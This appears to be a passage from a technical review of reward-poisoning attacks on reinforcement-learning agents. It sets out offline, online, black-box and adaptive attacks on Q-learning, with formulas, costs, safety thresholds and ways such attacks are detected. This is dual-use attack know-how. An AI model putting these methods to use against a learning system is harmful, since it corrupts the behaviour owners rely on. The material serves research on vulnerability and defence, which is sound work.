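### Linear-quadratic control

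Ma and colleagues apply the same idea to a learner without a table. In linear-quadratic control, a standard method in engineering, states and actions are lists of numbers, such as positions and forces. The next state is a linear function of the current state and action, plus noise. The reward is the negative of a quadratic loss, which typically grows with the square of the distance from a goal and the square of the effort. The learner fits the motion and the loss to the data, then computes the best controller. This controller always has the form

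action = K · state + k,

where the matrix K, called the gain, sets how strongly the controller reacts to the state, and k is a constant push.

A target policy must be linear, but the attacker may be unable to make the learner adopt even a linear policy. Suppose the state is a single number, the next state is the current state plus the action, and the goal is 0. If the state is 1, a gain of −0.5 moves it to 0.5. A gain of −1.5 moves it to −0.5, which is just as far from the goal but takes three times the effort, so the learner will never prefer it. A positive gain uses effort to move the state away from the goal. Whatever weights the learner puts on distance and effort, its best gain lies between −1 and 0. The attacker can't change this by altering the rewards, because the learner only fits losses that never reward distance from the goal and always penalize effort.

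Nguyen and Dao (2026), in *Data-Driven Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Linear Systems with Model Uncertainty*, study the reverse task of finding a loss that explains a given controller. They note that a standard loss cannot explain every gain that keeps a system stable. For example, the gain of −1.5 is stable because it halves the distance to the goal at every step, but no standard loss explains it. They cover such cases by adding a term to the loss that multiplies state and action. Once the motion, the gain and the weight on effort are fixed, the conditions for a standard loss are linear in the remaining unknowns, so software can test whether one exists.

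Ma and colleagues guarantee that the target controller is feasible by choosing their own loss and computing the best controller for it. The attack problem is still hard, because the learner constrains the weights on distance and effort to have the right sign when it fits them. They replace it with a stricter convex problem, in which the altered rewards must lead to weights with the right sign even without that constraint. The solution is a working attack, though a smaller change to the rewards may also work.

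### What the attacks cost in experiments

Ma and colleagues tested the tabular attack on two small mazes, using one record for every state-action pair, a margin of 0.1 and the Euclidean norm to measure the size of the change. In the first maze, the reward is −1 for each step into a white cell, −10 for each step into a grey cell and 2 for reaching the goal. The attack made the learner take a route through two grey cells instead of its original route. In the second maze, the reward is −1 for every step, 1 for reaching the nearer exit and 2 for reaching the farther one. The attack made the learner go to the farther exit instead of the nearer one.

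The linear-quadratic test simulated a vehicle on a plane. The learner received 400 records from a drive under random forces. On clean data, it learned to steer the vehicle to (0, 0), but the attacker wanted the vehicle to stop near (0, 1). After the attack, the learned controller matched the attacker's target to every digit Ma and colleagues report.

| Experiment | Euclidean cost | Euclidean size of the clean rewards | Total change, when minimised instead | Rewards altered in that case |
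|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze with grey cells | 2.64 | 21.61 | 3.27 | 1 |
| Maze with two exits | 0.38 | 11.09 | 1.05 | 12 of 124 |
| Vehicle | 0.73 | 112.94 | 5.44 | 10 of 400 |

In the vehicle test, the attack changed a typical reward by about 0.04, compared with a typical reward size of about 5.6. It barely changed the gain K. It mainly changed the constant push, whose second component went from about 0 to 1.35, so the vehicle reacts to displacements as before but heads for a different point. This is good evidence that small reward changes can move a controller's goal, but weaker evidence that they could make the controller behave in an arbitrary way.

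Comparing the cost with the size of the rewards can also mislead. The reviewer who thought feasibility was obvious noted that adding the same large number to every reward leaves the best policy unchanged but makes any attack look relatively smaller. In the two-state example, the attack has a cost of 2 and the clean rewards have a Euclidean size of 1.41. Adding 100 to every reward leaves the cost at 2 but raises the size of the rewards to 201, so the attack looks like a change of 1 percent. The reviewer suggested dividing the cost by the size of the rewards after subtracting their mean, which gives the same ratio in both cases.

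Minimising the total change instead of the Euclidean cost produced attacks that altered very few records. In the maze with grey cells, the attack only had to raise one reward, for the action "go up" at the goal, by 3.27. The learner's model let the agent stay at the goal forever and collect that reward repeatedly, so the agent accepted the two penalties to get there sooner. The attack relies on this setup, because a learner that treated the goal as the end of the episode would not count the repeated reward.

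Later work on larger learners also concentrates the changes on certain records. *Optimal Perturbation Budget Allocation for Data Poisoning in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) criticises attacks that set the same limit on changes to every record. Its attack puts most of the change on records with a large temporal-difference error, which is the difference between the value the learner predicted and the sum of the reward and the discounted value of the next state.

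These test problems are all small or idealised. The conference forwarded Ma and colleagues comments from an outside reader, who judged the problems far from real applications because the method covers only recorded data and simple learners.

### Where the method fails

The calculation assumes that the attacker knows how the learner turns data into a policy. A mistake about the discount factor alone can make an attack fail. Raising the reward for staying in B to 1.12 makes a learner with γ = 0.9 leave A, but a learner with γ = 0.85 stays in A because leaving is worth only 0.95 times as much as staying. The swap of rewards for "always move" works at any discount factor, since moving always beats staying by 1. An attack that puts the whole change on one of 100 records would fail against a learner that uses medians instead of averages, because one extreme value barely affects a median.

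Missing records are a more basic obstacle, since the attacker cannot change a reward that was never recorded. If the two-state dataset has no record of moving from A, the outcome depends on what the learner assumes about that action. A learner that assumes the worst will never move from A, whatever the other rewards are. *Reward-Poisoning Attacks on Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, McMahan and colleagues, 2022) proves that even one missing combination of state and actions makes the attack impossible against some learners.

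Their attack also works on learners that plan with ranges of plausible values instead of single estimates. For a single decision, the attacker has to raise the lower end of the target action's range above the upper end of every other action's range by at least the margin. The ranges typically narrow with the square root of the number of records. If each range extends 1/√n on either side of the average, the averages must differ by the margin plus 1 when each action has four records, and by the margin plus 0.2 when each has 100. An attack that only just separates the averages may therefore fail on a small dataset.

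Learners that use neural networks depart further from the assumptions. Most modern offline algorithms are pessimistic, meaning they avoid actions and states that the data cover poorly. Some subtract a penalty proportional to 1/√n from each reward, where n is the number of times the action was recorded, so an action recorded once loses ten times as much as one recorded 100 times. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) found that such algorithms can learn good behaviour from completely wrong rewards. They trained agents to control a simulated one-legged robot after replacing the rewards with zeros, random numbers or the negatives of the true rewards. Many of these agents outperformed the policy that had collected the data, and some outperformed agents trained on the true rewards.

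Li and colleagues trace this to pessimism combined with the way people collect data. Recordings often stop when something goes wrong, such as when a robot falls, so long recordings mostly show competent behaviour. An agent that tries to stay within the recorded situations therefore behaves competently almost regardless of the rewards. This unintended protection is weaker when the dataset contains a wide range of good and bad behaviour. Wrong rewards chosen without regard to the data are also a weaker test than a deliberate attack.

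Xu, Gumaste and Singh (2024), in *Universal Black-Box Reward Poisoning Attack against Offline Reinforcement Learning*, design an attack for pessimistic learners. They object that Ma and colleagues assume the learner finds the best policy overall, whereas a pessimistic learner finds the best policy among those the data cover well. Their attacker therefore looks for good and bad policies within the data and changes the rewards to make the bad ones look good and the good ones look bad. This worked against several current algorithms in most of their tests, even though the attacker did not know which algorithm the learner used. The attack aims only to make the learner perform badly, not to install a chosen target policy.

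Some attackers get around the limits of reward poisoning by altering other parts of the records, so protecting the rewards alone would not stop them. In linear-quadratic control, changing the recorded states distorts the learner's estimate of how the system moves, which changing the rewards cannot do. The attacker in *Policy Poisoning in Batch Learning for Linear Quadratic Control Systems* (2023) uses this distortion to install a target controller. In *Data Poisoning Attacks Can Systematically Destabilize Data-Driven Control Synthesis* (2026), altered states lead the designer to build a controller that makes the real system unstable.

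## Poisoning an agent while it learns, with a fixed change of rewards

An attacker who alters rewards while the agent learns has to repeat each change every time the agent takes the affected action, whereas an attacker who edits a recorded dataset makes each change only once. In the simplest online attack, the attacker decides in advance on a new reward for each action in each state and reports it whenever the agent takes that action. This can be much slower than an attack that reacts to what the agent has learned, but the attacker doesn't need to see the agent's Q-values. Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020) analysed such attacks in *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning*, for an attacker who knows the environment but not the learner's algorithm.

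### Comparing the target with its neighbours

Rakhsha and colleagues score a policy by its average reward per step over an endless run, without discounting. This suits tasks with no natural end, such as managing a warehouse's stock. The score is

ρ(π) = Σ μ(s) · R(s, π(s)),

where μ(s) is the share of steps that an agent following π spends in state s. The attack has to make the target policy score higher than every other policy by at least a margin ε. In an environment with 100 states and two actions, there are about 10³⁰ other policies, far too many to check.

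The attacker only has to check the target's neighbours, which are the policies that differ from it in a single state. There are 100 of them in the same environment. If the target outscores every neighbour by at least ε, it outscores every other policy by at least ε too. The proof uses the fact that a target that outscores all its neighbours is the best policy overall. If another policy differs from the target in several states, switching to the target's action in at least one of those states therefore doesn't lower its score. Repeating this until only one difference remains gives a neighbour that scores at least as well as the original policy. Since that neighbour scores at least ε below the target, so does the original policy.

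The proof assumes that every policy keeps visiting every state. The two-state example violates this assumption because an agent can stay in A forever, but it would satisfy the assumption if the agent always had a small chance of moving to the other state.

A margin on scores differs from the margin on Q-values in the previous section. If a neighbour takes action a in state s, then

ρ(target) − ρ(neighbour) = μ(s) · (Q(s, target action) − Q(s, a)),

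where μ(s) is the share of time the neighbour spends in s and the Q-values assume that the agent follows the target afterwards. The gap between the Q-values must therefore be at least ε/μ(s). If the neighbour spends 1 percent of its time in s, a margin of 0.1 on the score requires a gap of 10. Departures in rarely visited states hardly affect the score, so the attacker has to make them look very bad.

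*Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks* (Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues, 2020) extends the analysis to discounted rewards. It multiplies the discounted total by 1 − γ to turn it into an average, and gives early steps more weight in μ(s). The comparison with neighbours then works the same way.

### Why the best offline attack is a poor online attack

In the two-state example, staying earns a reward of 1 and moving earns 0, and the attacker wants the agent to always move. The best attack Ma and colleagues found for a recorded dataset swaps these two rewards. Used online, the swap changes the reward by 1 at every step, whatever the agent does. The attacker must keep changing 0 to 1 even after the agent has learned to always move, so the total change over T steps is T.

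The attacker can instead leave the reward for moving at 0 and lower the reward for staying from 1 to −1. Always moving then has a value of 0 and staying once has a value of −1, so the margin is still 1. Each alteration now changes the reward by 2 instead of 1, but the attacker makes it only when the agent stays. The table assumes a learner that stays √T times in T steps.

| Steps | Times the agent stays | Total change, swapping the rewards | Total change, penalising staying |
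|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 10,000 | 200 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 2,000 |
| 100,000,000 | 10,000 | 100,000,000 | 20,000 |

The swap requires less poisoning only if the agent stays in more than half of all steps, which would mean the attack was barely working. An online attacker should therefore leave the rewards of target actions unchanged and penalise departures from them. The same principle applies to bandits, but in an MDP the attacker must also calculate each penalty based on what the agent can earn later. The attack also requires a system that accepts negative rewards.

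### The size of the penalties

Leaving the target's rewards alone also makes the calculation easier. The value of following the target policy stays fixed, so a penalty on one action affects only the comparison between that action and the target. Rakhsha and colleagues show that the smallest sufficient penalty is

penalty(s, a) = (ρ(neighbour) − ρ(target) + ε) / μ(s),

or zero if this number is negative. In the two-state example, the neighbour that stays in A earns an average of 1, the target earns 0, and the neighbour ends up spending all its time in A. With a margin of 1, the penalty is (1 − 0 + 1)/1 = 2. The formula gives the best attack of this kind whether the attacker wants to minimise the total change or the largest single one.

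If rewards have no limits, an attacker can use these penalties to force any target without changing the target's own rewards. The penalties also give an upper bound on how much the attacker must change the reward table when altering it once, before a planning agent reads it. The corresponding lower bound is ω/2 times the largest penalty, where ω measures the smallest overlap between the next-state probabilities of any two actions, in the same or different states. When actions lead reliably to different states, ω is small and the lower bound becomes uninformative. In the two-state example, the lower bound is zero, although any attack with a margin of 1 must change some reward by at least 1.

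For an online learner, Rakhsha and colleagues bound the expected number of departures from the target by

(μ_max / ε) · (regret + 2 · V_max).

The regret is the learner's expected regret in the altered environment, μ_max is the largest μ(s) among the neighbours, and V_max is the largest absolute value of any state under the target policy, measured relative to the average reward. The total change to the rewards is at most this number times the largest penalty. If the regret grows more slowly than T, so does the total change, which means that attacking a good learner takes less change to the rewards.

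As with bandits, smaller penalties can add up to a larger total change. Suppose the learner in the two-state example has a regret of 1,000. With a margin of 1, the penalty is 2 and the bound allows up to 1,000 departures, for a total change of up to 2,000. With a margin of 0.1, the penalty falls to 1.1, but the bound allows up to 10,000 departures, for a total of up to 11,000.

The discounted version replaces regret with the number of steps in which the learner takes an action that no near-optimal policy would take. This number must also grow more slowly than T, which it doesn't if the learner never reduces its random exploration.

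### Altering transitions as well

An attacker may find it easier to change the state an action leads to than the reward it earns. Rakhsha and colleagues give the example of inventory management, where supply and demand determine the next state. A transition attack can make a departure from the target policy less attractive by sending the agent to a bad state afterwards.

Unlike a reward attack, a transition attack can be impossible. In the two-state example, moving earns 0 in both states and staying earns 1, so no change to the transitions can make "always move" the better policy. More generally, if all rewards lie within ε of each other, changing the order in which the agent visits states cannot create a margin larger than ε. Rakhsha and colleagues prove that the attack is feasible if every departure that the attacker still has to discourage satisfies

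R(s, target action) − R(s, a) + B(s) − V_min − δ · (V_max − V_min) ≥ ε · (1 + D).

In this condition, V_max and V_min are the highest and lowest values of any state under the target policy, and B(s) is the expected value of the state that follows the target action. D is the longest expected time the target policy takes to get from one state to another. The attacker must keep at least a fraction δ of each original transition probability, so that every state remains reachable. The left side compares taking the target action with taking another action and almost always landing in the worst state. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so an attack may exist even when the condition does not hold.

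The extended analysis lets the attacker combine both kinds of change, with a price C_r for each unit of reward change and C_p for each unit of probability change. Sending an action's outcome from a state of value V to the worst state is cheaper than lowering its reward when

γ · C_r · (V − V_min) > 2 · C_p.

The factor of 2 appears because removing probability from one state and adding it to another count as separate changes. With the weights used in the experiments, C_r = 3 and C_p = 1, the attacker does better by changing transitions than rewards when the discounted difference in value between the two states exceeds 2/3.

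Finding the best combined attack is a non-convex problem, so a solver may return a solution that is not the best. If the attacker does not change the target's rewards and transitions, the problem becomes convex and splits into a separate small problem for each non-target action in each state.

### What the experiments found

Rakhsha and colleagues tested the attacks on a four-state chain and a navigation task with nine states. Both environments have two actions per state, which work as intended with probability 0.9 and otherwise send the agent to a random state. In the chain, the target policy is to go right in every state. Reward attacks were feasible at every margin tested, up to 1. Attacks on transitions alone became infeasible in the chain at margins above 0.85 with average rewards, and above 0.75 with discounted rewards and γ = 0.99.

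Rakhsha and colleagues measured attacks on a planning agent by the largest change they made in any state. By this measure, attacks that altered both rewards and transitions could be much smaller than attacks that altered only one. They were also much smaller than combined attacks that left the target policy's rewards and transitions untouched. But when the researchers lengthened the chain, these attacks took far longer to compute than the others.

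| What the attacker may change | Time for 4 states | Time for 100 states |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards | 0.01 s | 0.61 s |
| Transitions | 3.09 s | 127 s |
| Both, but only for non-target actions | 0.06 s | 1.27 s |
| Both, for any action | 8.35 s | 273 s |

The online tests, which used a margin of 0.1 and averaged results over 20 runs, reversed the ranking of the attacks by cost. The total cost grew in proportion to time when the attack changed the rewards or transitions of target actions. When it didn't change them, the agent learned the target policy and the average cost stayed low. The average cost and the share of steps on which the agent departed from the target policy both kept falling against UCRL, a learner with sublinear regret, but levelled off against Q-learning with a constant exploration rate of 0.001.

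These results are good evidence for the choice between the two kinds of attack, since they match the theory in both environments, but they don't show how larger learners would respond. Rakhsha and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments don't show which learning algorithms are most vulnerable, and they leave large and continuous environments to future work.

### Attacking unknown learners in an unknown environment

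The penalties depend on rewards and transitions that a real attacker may not know. *Reward Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning* (Rakhsha, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) presents U2, an attack for an attacker who starts with no knowledge of the environment or the learners' algorithms. L learners enter the same environment one after another, each for T steps. For example, many personal assistants might learn the same task for different users. The attacker sees every state, action and true reward, and can replace the reward.

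U2 requires competent learners. Each learner may take clearly suboptimal actions in only a sublinear number of steps, and it must find a policy within α of the best with probability at least 1 − β. Several standard algorithms have such guarantees, including UCRL2 and UCBVI. U2's own guarantee requires β to be below 1/(8SA), where S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and α to be below about a third of the smallest share of time that any policy spends in any state. In the two-state example, the limit on β means a learner could fail in at most about 3 percent of attempts.

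In the exploration phase, the attacker replaces every reward with a fair coin flip, 1 or 0, whatever the learner does. This makes the learner collect data for the attacker, because it has to try every action in every state many times to meet its guarantee. If it rarely tried some action, it could not tell whether that action gave a reward of 1 slightly more or slightly less than half the time. Every good policy would use the action in the first case and none would in the second, so whatever the learner decided, it would be wrong in one of these cases more often than its guarantee allows. The proven minimum number of tries grows with 1/α², so a learner that is twice as precise has to give the attacker four times as much data.

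From these observations, the attacker estimates the rewards and transitions, with a range of error for each. In the attack phase, it chooses penalties large enough for every environment consistent with the data:

penalty(s, a) = Q_high(s, a) − V_low(s) + ε / μ_low(s),

or zero if this is negative. Q_high is the highest plausible value of the departure, V_low is the lowest plausible value of following the target, and μ_low is the lowest plausible share of time the departing policy spends in s. The attacker still leaves the target's rewards alone. It starts the attack phase once it can guarantee that no penalty exceeds the one a fully informed attacker would use by more than a chosen amount m.

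### The price of ignorance

Rakhsha and colleagues measure the cost as the average change to the reward per step, plus a charge λ for each step in which a learner departs from the target. A fully informed attacker pays at most

(largest penalty + λ) · N / T,

where N bounds the number of departures per learner. With high probability, U2 adds at most m · N/T for its oversized penalties and an amount proportional to k/L for exploration, where k bounds the number of learners used to explore. Since k grows only with the logarithm of L, the exploration cost per step tends to zero as the number of learners grows.

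The attacker may first need a lot of exploration, which these limits do not show. Suppose 10,000 learners face the two-state example for a million steps each, with γ = 0.9. The attacker allows for reward noise with a standard deviation of 1 and accepts a 5 percent chance that its error ranges are wrong. With m = 1, the rule for ending exploration requires at least 17 million observations of each action in each state, which would take at least 69 learners. With m = 0.1, it requires a hundred times as many observations, and so at least 6,900 learners. The attacker in this example would do better to accept penalties that are too large than to use most of the learners to measure them. With γ = 0.99, the number of observations required rises about ten thousandfold, because small errors in the estimates add up over a longer future.

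Part of this cost comes from cautious error ranges, so an attacker willing to risk failure could start sooner. An attacker who had already watched other agents in the same environment could use those observations and skip the exploration phase. Rakhsha and colleagues tested none of this in experiments, so U2 shows that an attack is possible without prior knowledge but gives little idea of what it would cost on a real system.

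In later methods, the attacker learns about the environment in other ways. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues first alter rewards to steer the learner towards the target policy. They then estimate the target's Q-values from the true rewards collected along the way, and switch to penalising departures from the target. Their guarantee holds only if the attacker's estimates pass a set of checks. *Online Poisoning Attack Against Reinforcement Learning under Black-box Environments* describes an attack that adjusts both rewards and transitions step by step, using samples to estimate which adjustment would help the attacker, and tests it in a maze.

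### How such an attack fails or becomes visible

If the share of steps on which the learner departs from the target stops falling, the attack may be failing. Constant exploration causes some departures that no penalty can remove, about 500 per million steps with two actions and an exploration rate of 0.001. A much higher share suggests that the penalties are too small or that the learner lacks the guarantees the attack relies on.

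The total change to the rewards should also level off as the agent learns. If it keeps growing in proportion to time while the agent follows the target, the attack is probably altering the target's own rewards, as the swap does in the two-state example. The attack may still be working, but the attacker will have to keep changing rewards indefinitely.

The learner's owner can check whether reported rewards differ from true rewards for only some actions. In the two-state example, a trusted test would give 1 for staying and 0 for moving, but the logged rewards are −1 and 0. Checking random entries is inefficient. If 1,000 of a million rewards are false, a random sample of 100 has only about a 10 percent chance of including one. But every logged reward for staying is false, so checking a single one would expose the attack. Logged rewards that differ between actions are not suspicious in themselves,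 because some actions really are worse.

The exploration phase of U2 is easier to notice. Every action in every state gives a reward of 1 about half the time, so an owner who knows of even one action that should reliably give more reward than another could see that the rewards are wrong.

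## Attacks that react to the agent's learning

With a fixed change of rewards, the attacker has to wait until the agent happens to try the right actions in the right states. An attacker who sees the agent's current Q-values can choose each change to suit them, and can lead the agent to a particular state by rewarding the steps towards it. Zhang and colleagues worked out what such an attacker can achieve against Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps a table of estimated Q-values and corrects one entry after every step. When the agent takes action a in state s and lands in s′, it sets

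Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · (r + δ + γ · max Q(s′, a′)).

The learning rate α determines how far one experience moves the estimate, r is the true reward, and δ is the attacker's change to it. The attacker can choose a new δ at every step, but its size cannot exceed Δ.

### What a cap on each change guarantees

The cap limits how far the attacker can push the Q-values. Suppose two other learners start with the same Q-table and go through the same states and actions as the agent, but one always receives the true reward plus Δ and the other always receives the true reward minus Δ. A higher reward or next-state value leads to a higher updated Q-value, so the agent's Q-values always stay between those of the two learners.

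These two learners receive consistent rewards, so their estimates settle. An extra Δ at every step raises the value of every action by Δ(1 + γ + γ² + …) = Δ/(1 − γ), and losing Δ at every step lowers it by the same amount, so one learner settles that far above the true Q-values and the other that far below. The agent's estimates must end up between the two, within Δ/(1 − γ) of the true Q-values, even if the attacker keeps them from ever settling. The proof assumes that the agent keeps trying every action in every state and that its learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace. The range cannot be narrower, because an attacker who always adds Δ, or always subtracts it, pushes the estimates to its edge.

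The attacker can therefore close a gap between two Q-values only if the gap is at most 2Δ/(1 − γ). Zhang and colleagues derive two safety thresholds for the cap from this, and a third above which an attack is certain to work:

- First threshold: ½(1 − γ) × the smallest gap, in any state, between the best action and the runner-up
- Second threshold: ½(1 − γ) × the largest gap, in any state, between the best action and the target action
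- Third threshold: ½(1 + γ) × the same largest gap

If the cap is below the first threshold, the attacker cannot permanently change any of the agent's decisions, and the agent eventually learns the policy it would have learned without the attack. If the cap is below the second threshold, the attacker cannot enforce the target policy, although the agent may not settle on the original best policy either. The third threshold comes from the construction used for Ma and colleagues' upper bound for recorded data. That construction raises the Q-values of the target actions and lowers the others by the same amount.

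In the two-state example, where staying is worth 10, moving is worth 9 and γ = 0.9, every gap is 1. For the target "always move", the first two thresholds are 0.05 and the third is 0.95. The smallest cap that works is just above 0.5, which lets an attacker lower the reward for staying to just under 0.5 and raise the reward for moving to just over 0.5. Moving is then the better choice in both states.

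Watching the Q-values would not help an attacker with a smaller cap. An agent that always moves earns at most Δ per step, so moving is worth at most 10Δ. Staying once earns at least 1 − Δ and delays the rewards from moving by one step, which reduces their value by a tenth, or at most Δ. Moving can be better only if Δ exceeds 1 − Δ, which requires Δ > 1/2.

The third threshold is nearly twice as high as necessary because its construction keeps the Q-values close to their original level. The construction raises the reward for moving to just over 0.95 and lowers the reward for staying to just under 0.95. Subtracting 0.45 from all these rewards leaves the agent's preferences unchanged and gives the attack with a cap of 0.5.

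The thresholds are the same for the target "leave A, then stay in B", but this target is far easier to force.

| Target policy | Second threshold | Third threshold | Smallest cap that works, just above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always move | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.5 |
| Leave A, then stay in B | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

With a cap of 0.06, the attacker can add 0.06 to the reward for leaving A and for every later step in B, which makes leaving A worth 9.6. If the attacker also subtracts 0.06 from the reward for staying in A, staying there forever is worth only 9.4. The second threshold is therefore exact for one target and ten times too low for the other. The third threshold is (1 + γ)/(1 − γ) times the second, a ratio of 19 here and 199 when γ = 0.99, so the thresholds are least informative for agents that look far ahead.

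Based on the safety thresholds, Zhang and colleagues recommend designing rewards with a large gap between good and bad actions, because this makes an agent harder to poison.

### Why fixed attacks can be slow

An attack that is certain to work can still take too long to matter. For a fixed attack above the third threshold, Zhang and colleagues bound the number of rounds in which the agent's policy is not the target policy. This bound grows with the fifth power of the covering time, which is the time the agent needs to try every action in every state. The covering time can be exponential in the number of states, so the bound can be too.

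This happens in their chain of five states, where each move gives a reward of −0.1 and reaching the goal at the right-hand end gives a reward of 1. The attacker wants the agent to go right everywhere except at the left-hand end, where it should walk into the wall. A fixed attack has to make going right attractive from the beginning, so the agent seldom visits the left-hand end, the only state where it still has something to learn.

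According to the equations in the paper's appendix, an agent that starts next to the goal and goes left in one step out of twenty takes an average of 20 steps to get one state left of its start, 420 to get two states left and 8,040 to reach the left-hand end. Each additional state multiplies the time by about 19, so adding a sixth state raises the average time to reach the end to about 153,000 steps.

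### The Fast Adaptive Attack

The Fast Adaptive Attack avoids this wait by giving the agent temporary goals. It works on one target state at a time:

1. The attacker ranks the target states by their distance from the start, farthest first.
2. For the first state on the list, the attacker works out the quickest route there and teaches the agent to follow it.
3. When the agent arrives, the attacker teaches it the target action for that state.
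4. The attacker moves on to the next state on the list, without disturbing the target actions it has already taught.

In the chain, the attacker first teaches the agent to go left, then to walk into the wall at the end, and only then to go right in the other states. The order matters because if the agent first learned to go right in the second state from the left, it could get past that state only by a random step.

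The attacker teaches each desired action by making the smallest reward change that has an immediate effect. If the agent takes the desired action, the attacker raises the reward just enough for that action to have the highest value in the agent's table after the update. If the agent takes another action, the attacker lowers the reward just enough for that action's value to fall below the desired action's. On average, this takes at most |A|/(1 − ε) visits to a state, where |A| is the number of actions and ε is the exploration rate.

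Suppose the agent in the two-state example has learned the true Q-values, its learning rate is 0.9, and the attacker wants it to always move, with a margin of 0.1. When the agent stays in A, the attacker subtracts 1.22 from the reward. The update lowers the estimate for staying by 0.9 × 1.22 = 1.1, to 8.9, so the agent prefers to move. The same change flips its preference in B. With a learning rate of 0.1, each experience changes the estimate less, and the attacker would have to subtract 11. The attack therefore needs a high cap to work quickly, especially against slow learners.

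The attack can also require a large total change to the rewards. Once the agent in the example always moves, its estimate for moving would fall from 9 towards 0, the true value of that policy. The attack prevents this by adding 0.9 to the reward at every move, so the total change grows for as long as the agent keeps moving.

### How fast the attack is

If the cap is high enough that the attacker never has to cut a change short, the number of rounds before the agent adopts the target policy for good is on average at most

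k · |S||A|H/(1 − ε) + |A|/(1 − ε) · (|A|/ε)^k · D.

Here k is the number of target states, |S| is the total number of states, H is the length of the longest episode, and D is the longest expected time the agent needs to get from one state to another by the best route. The first term covers teaching the agent the routes, and the second covers the travelling. The factor (|A|/ε)^k appears because a target action the agent has already learned may lead away from the next target state, and the agent then gets past only by taking a random step.

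With two actions and ε = 0.1, this factor is 20 for one target state, 8,000 for three and about ten trillion for ten. The bound is polynomial in the number of states |S| only if the number of target states grows no faster than log |S| and D is also polynomial in |S|. In grid worlds, D grows no faster than |S|².

Other environments are harder for the attacker. *The Sample Complexity of Teaching-by-Reinforcement on Q-Learning* (Zhang, Bharti and colleagues, 2020) studies a teacher who sees the Q-table and sets the rewards freely. In the hardest case, the agent has to pass through a row of d states in which any wrong step sends it to a dead end until the episode is over. The teaching time grows in proportion to (1/(1 − ε))^d even if the teacher can also choose among the possible next states, so an attacker who controls only the rewards cannot do better. With ε = 0.1, this factor is about 190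 for a row of 50 states and 38,000 for a row of 100.

### Tests, including attacks found by deep reinforcement learning

Zhang and colleagues tested the attacks on Q-learners with ε = 0.1, γ = 0.9 and a constant learning rate of 0.9. In the five-state chain, the first two thresholds are both 0.0069 and the third is 0.132. In simulations, the Fast Adaptive Attack needed a cap of about 1 to make all its changes in full.

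| Attack on the five-state chain | Cap | Rounds without the target policy, out of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed change | 0.2 | 9,430 |
| Fast Adaptive Attack | 1 | 30 |
| Fast Adaptive Attack, improved by deep reinforcement learning | 1 | 13 |

The adaptive attacks in the table had a cap five times as high as the fixed attack's, but this explains little of the difference, because the best fixed attacks improved only slightly with a higher cap. At a cap of 0.1, the adaptive attacks were no faster than the fixed ones. All of them still worked, even though that cap is below the third threshold.

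In chains of 3 to 12 states with a cap of 2, attack time grew exponentially with chain length for the best fixed attack but only linearly for the adaptive attacks, which is better than their bound guarantees.

To improve on the hand-made attack, Zhang and colleagues treated the attacker's task as an MDP. Its state consists of the agent's situation and Q-table, the attacker's action is the change δ, and the transitions include the agent's learning. Counting the rounds in which the agent doesn't follow the target policy gives the attacker little guidance, so they replaced this count with the amount by which the Q-values of other actions still exceed those of the target actions. They solved the problem with TD3, a deep reinforcement learning algorithm for continuous actions.

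In four tests, TD3 alone never taught the agent all the target actions. Zhang and colleagues suspect that it explored too little to find the rarer target states. It did better when it learned a correction to the hand-made Fast Adaptive Attack. In a grid of 10 × 10 cells, this combination forced one target policy in about 500 steps, compared with 1,000 for the Fast Adaptive Attack alone. The Fast Adaptive Attack had lost time by starting with the farthest cell, which lay in the middle of the route through the target states. The correction helped little with another target policy, whose route began at that cell.

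TD3 trained for 5,000 episodes of 1,000 steps each, so the attack that took 13 rounds came after up to five million steps of training. An attacker could do that training only with a faithful copy of both the environment and the learner.

A test in the appendix replaces the Q-table with a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that estimates Q-values. The agent had learned to balance a pole on a moving cart for the full 200 steps of an episode, with a reward of 1 per step. The attacker only wanted to ruin its performance. The attack found by TD3 did this much faster than a fixed attack that subtracts 1.1 at every step, which makes each step's reward -0.1 and so favors letting the pole fall early. Zhang and colleagues froze all but the last layer of the network to keep the attacker's problem small. The test therefore suggests that the approach can extend beyond tables, but it doesn't show that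 an attacker could install a chosen policy in a full-sized network.

### Attackers who ignore the learner's progress

Huang and Zhu (2019), in *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning Under Adversarial Manipulations on Cost Signals*, had earlier analysed a weaker attacker of Q-learning, whose changes depend only on the state and the action. Their agent minimises costs instead of maximising rewards. Because the same action in the same state always has the same altered cost, Q-learning converges, and the attacker can calculate in advance what the agent will learn. The agent learns the target policy exactly when every other action satisfies

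altered cost(s, a) > V(s) − γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′),

where V(s) is the total discounted cost of following the target policy from s under the altered costs. In words, departing from the target once and then returning to it must cost more than following it throughout. Finding the smallest change that meets this condition is a convex problem if the attacker measures the change by its Euclidean size.

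Huang and Zhu also define a robust region around the true costs, within which no falsification can produce the target policy. When the size of a falsification is measured by its largest change to any single cost, the region's radius equals the second threshold of Zhang and colleagues, who extended the guarantee to attackers who react to the Q-values.

Huang and Zhu illustrate the region with an agent that controls the valve of a hydroelectric reservoir. The attacker wants the agent to keep the valve shut when the reservoir is full, so that it overflows. Shutting the valve in that state costs 30, while opening it earns 5. With a discount factor of 0.8, the radius is 3.53, so an attacker who can change each cost by at most 3.5 must fail. The exact condition gives a minimum change of about 17.7, five times the radius, so the guarantee is valid but very cautious, as in the two-state example.

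An attacker may not need access to every state. Huang and Zhu show that, in the reservoir example, falsifying only the costs at the full level can make the agent open the valve at the two lower levels and shut it at the full one, whatever the true costs at the lower levels. A very high cost at the full level makes the agent drain the reservoir to avoid reaching that level, and an even higher cost for opening the valve there makes it keep the valve shut if the reservoir does fill.

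Huang and Zhu call their attacks stealthy because the altered costs are consistent. The Fast Adaptive Attack's altered rewards are not. In the two-state example, the agent receives −0.22 the first time it stays in A, but 0.8 when it later stays there to explore, because by then a smaller change is enough. An owner who knows that the true reward never varies can detect the attack from these two log entries. Detection would be harder if the rewards were noisy.

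### The attack as a decision problem

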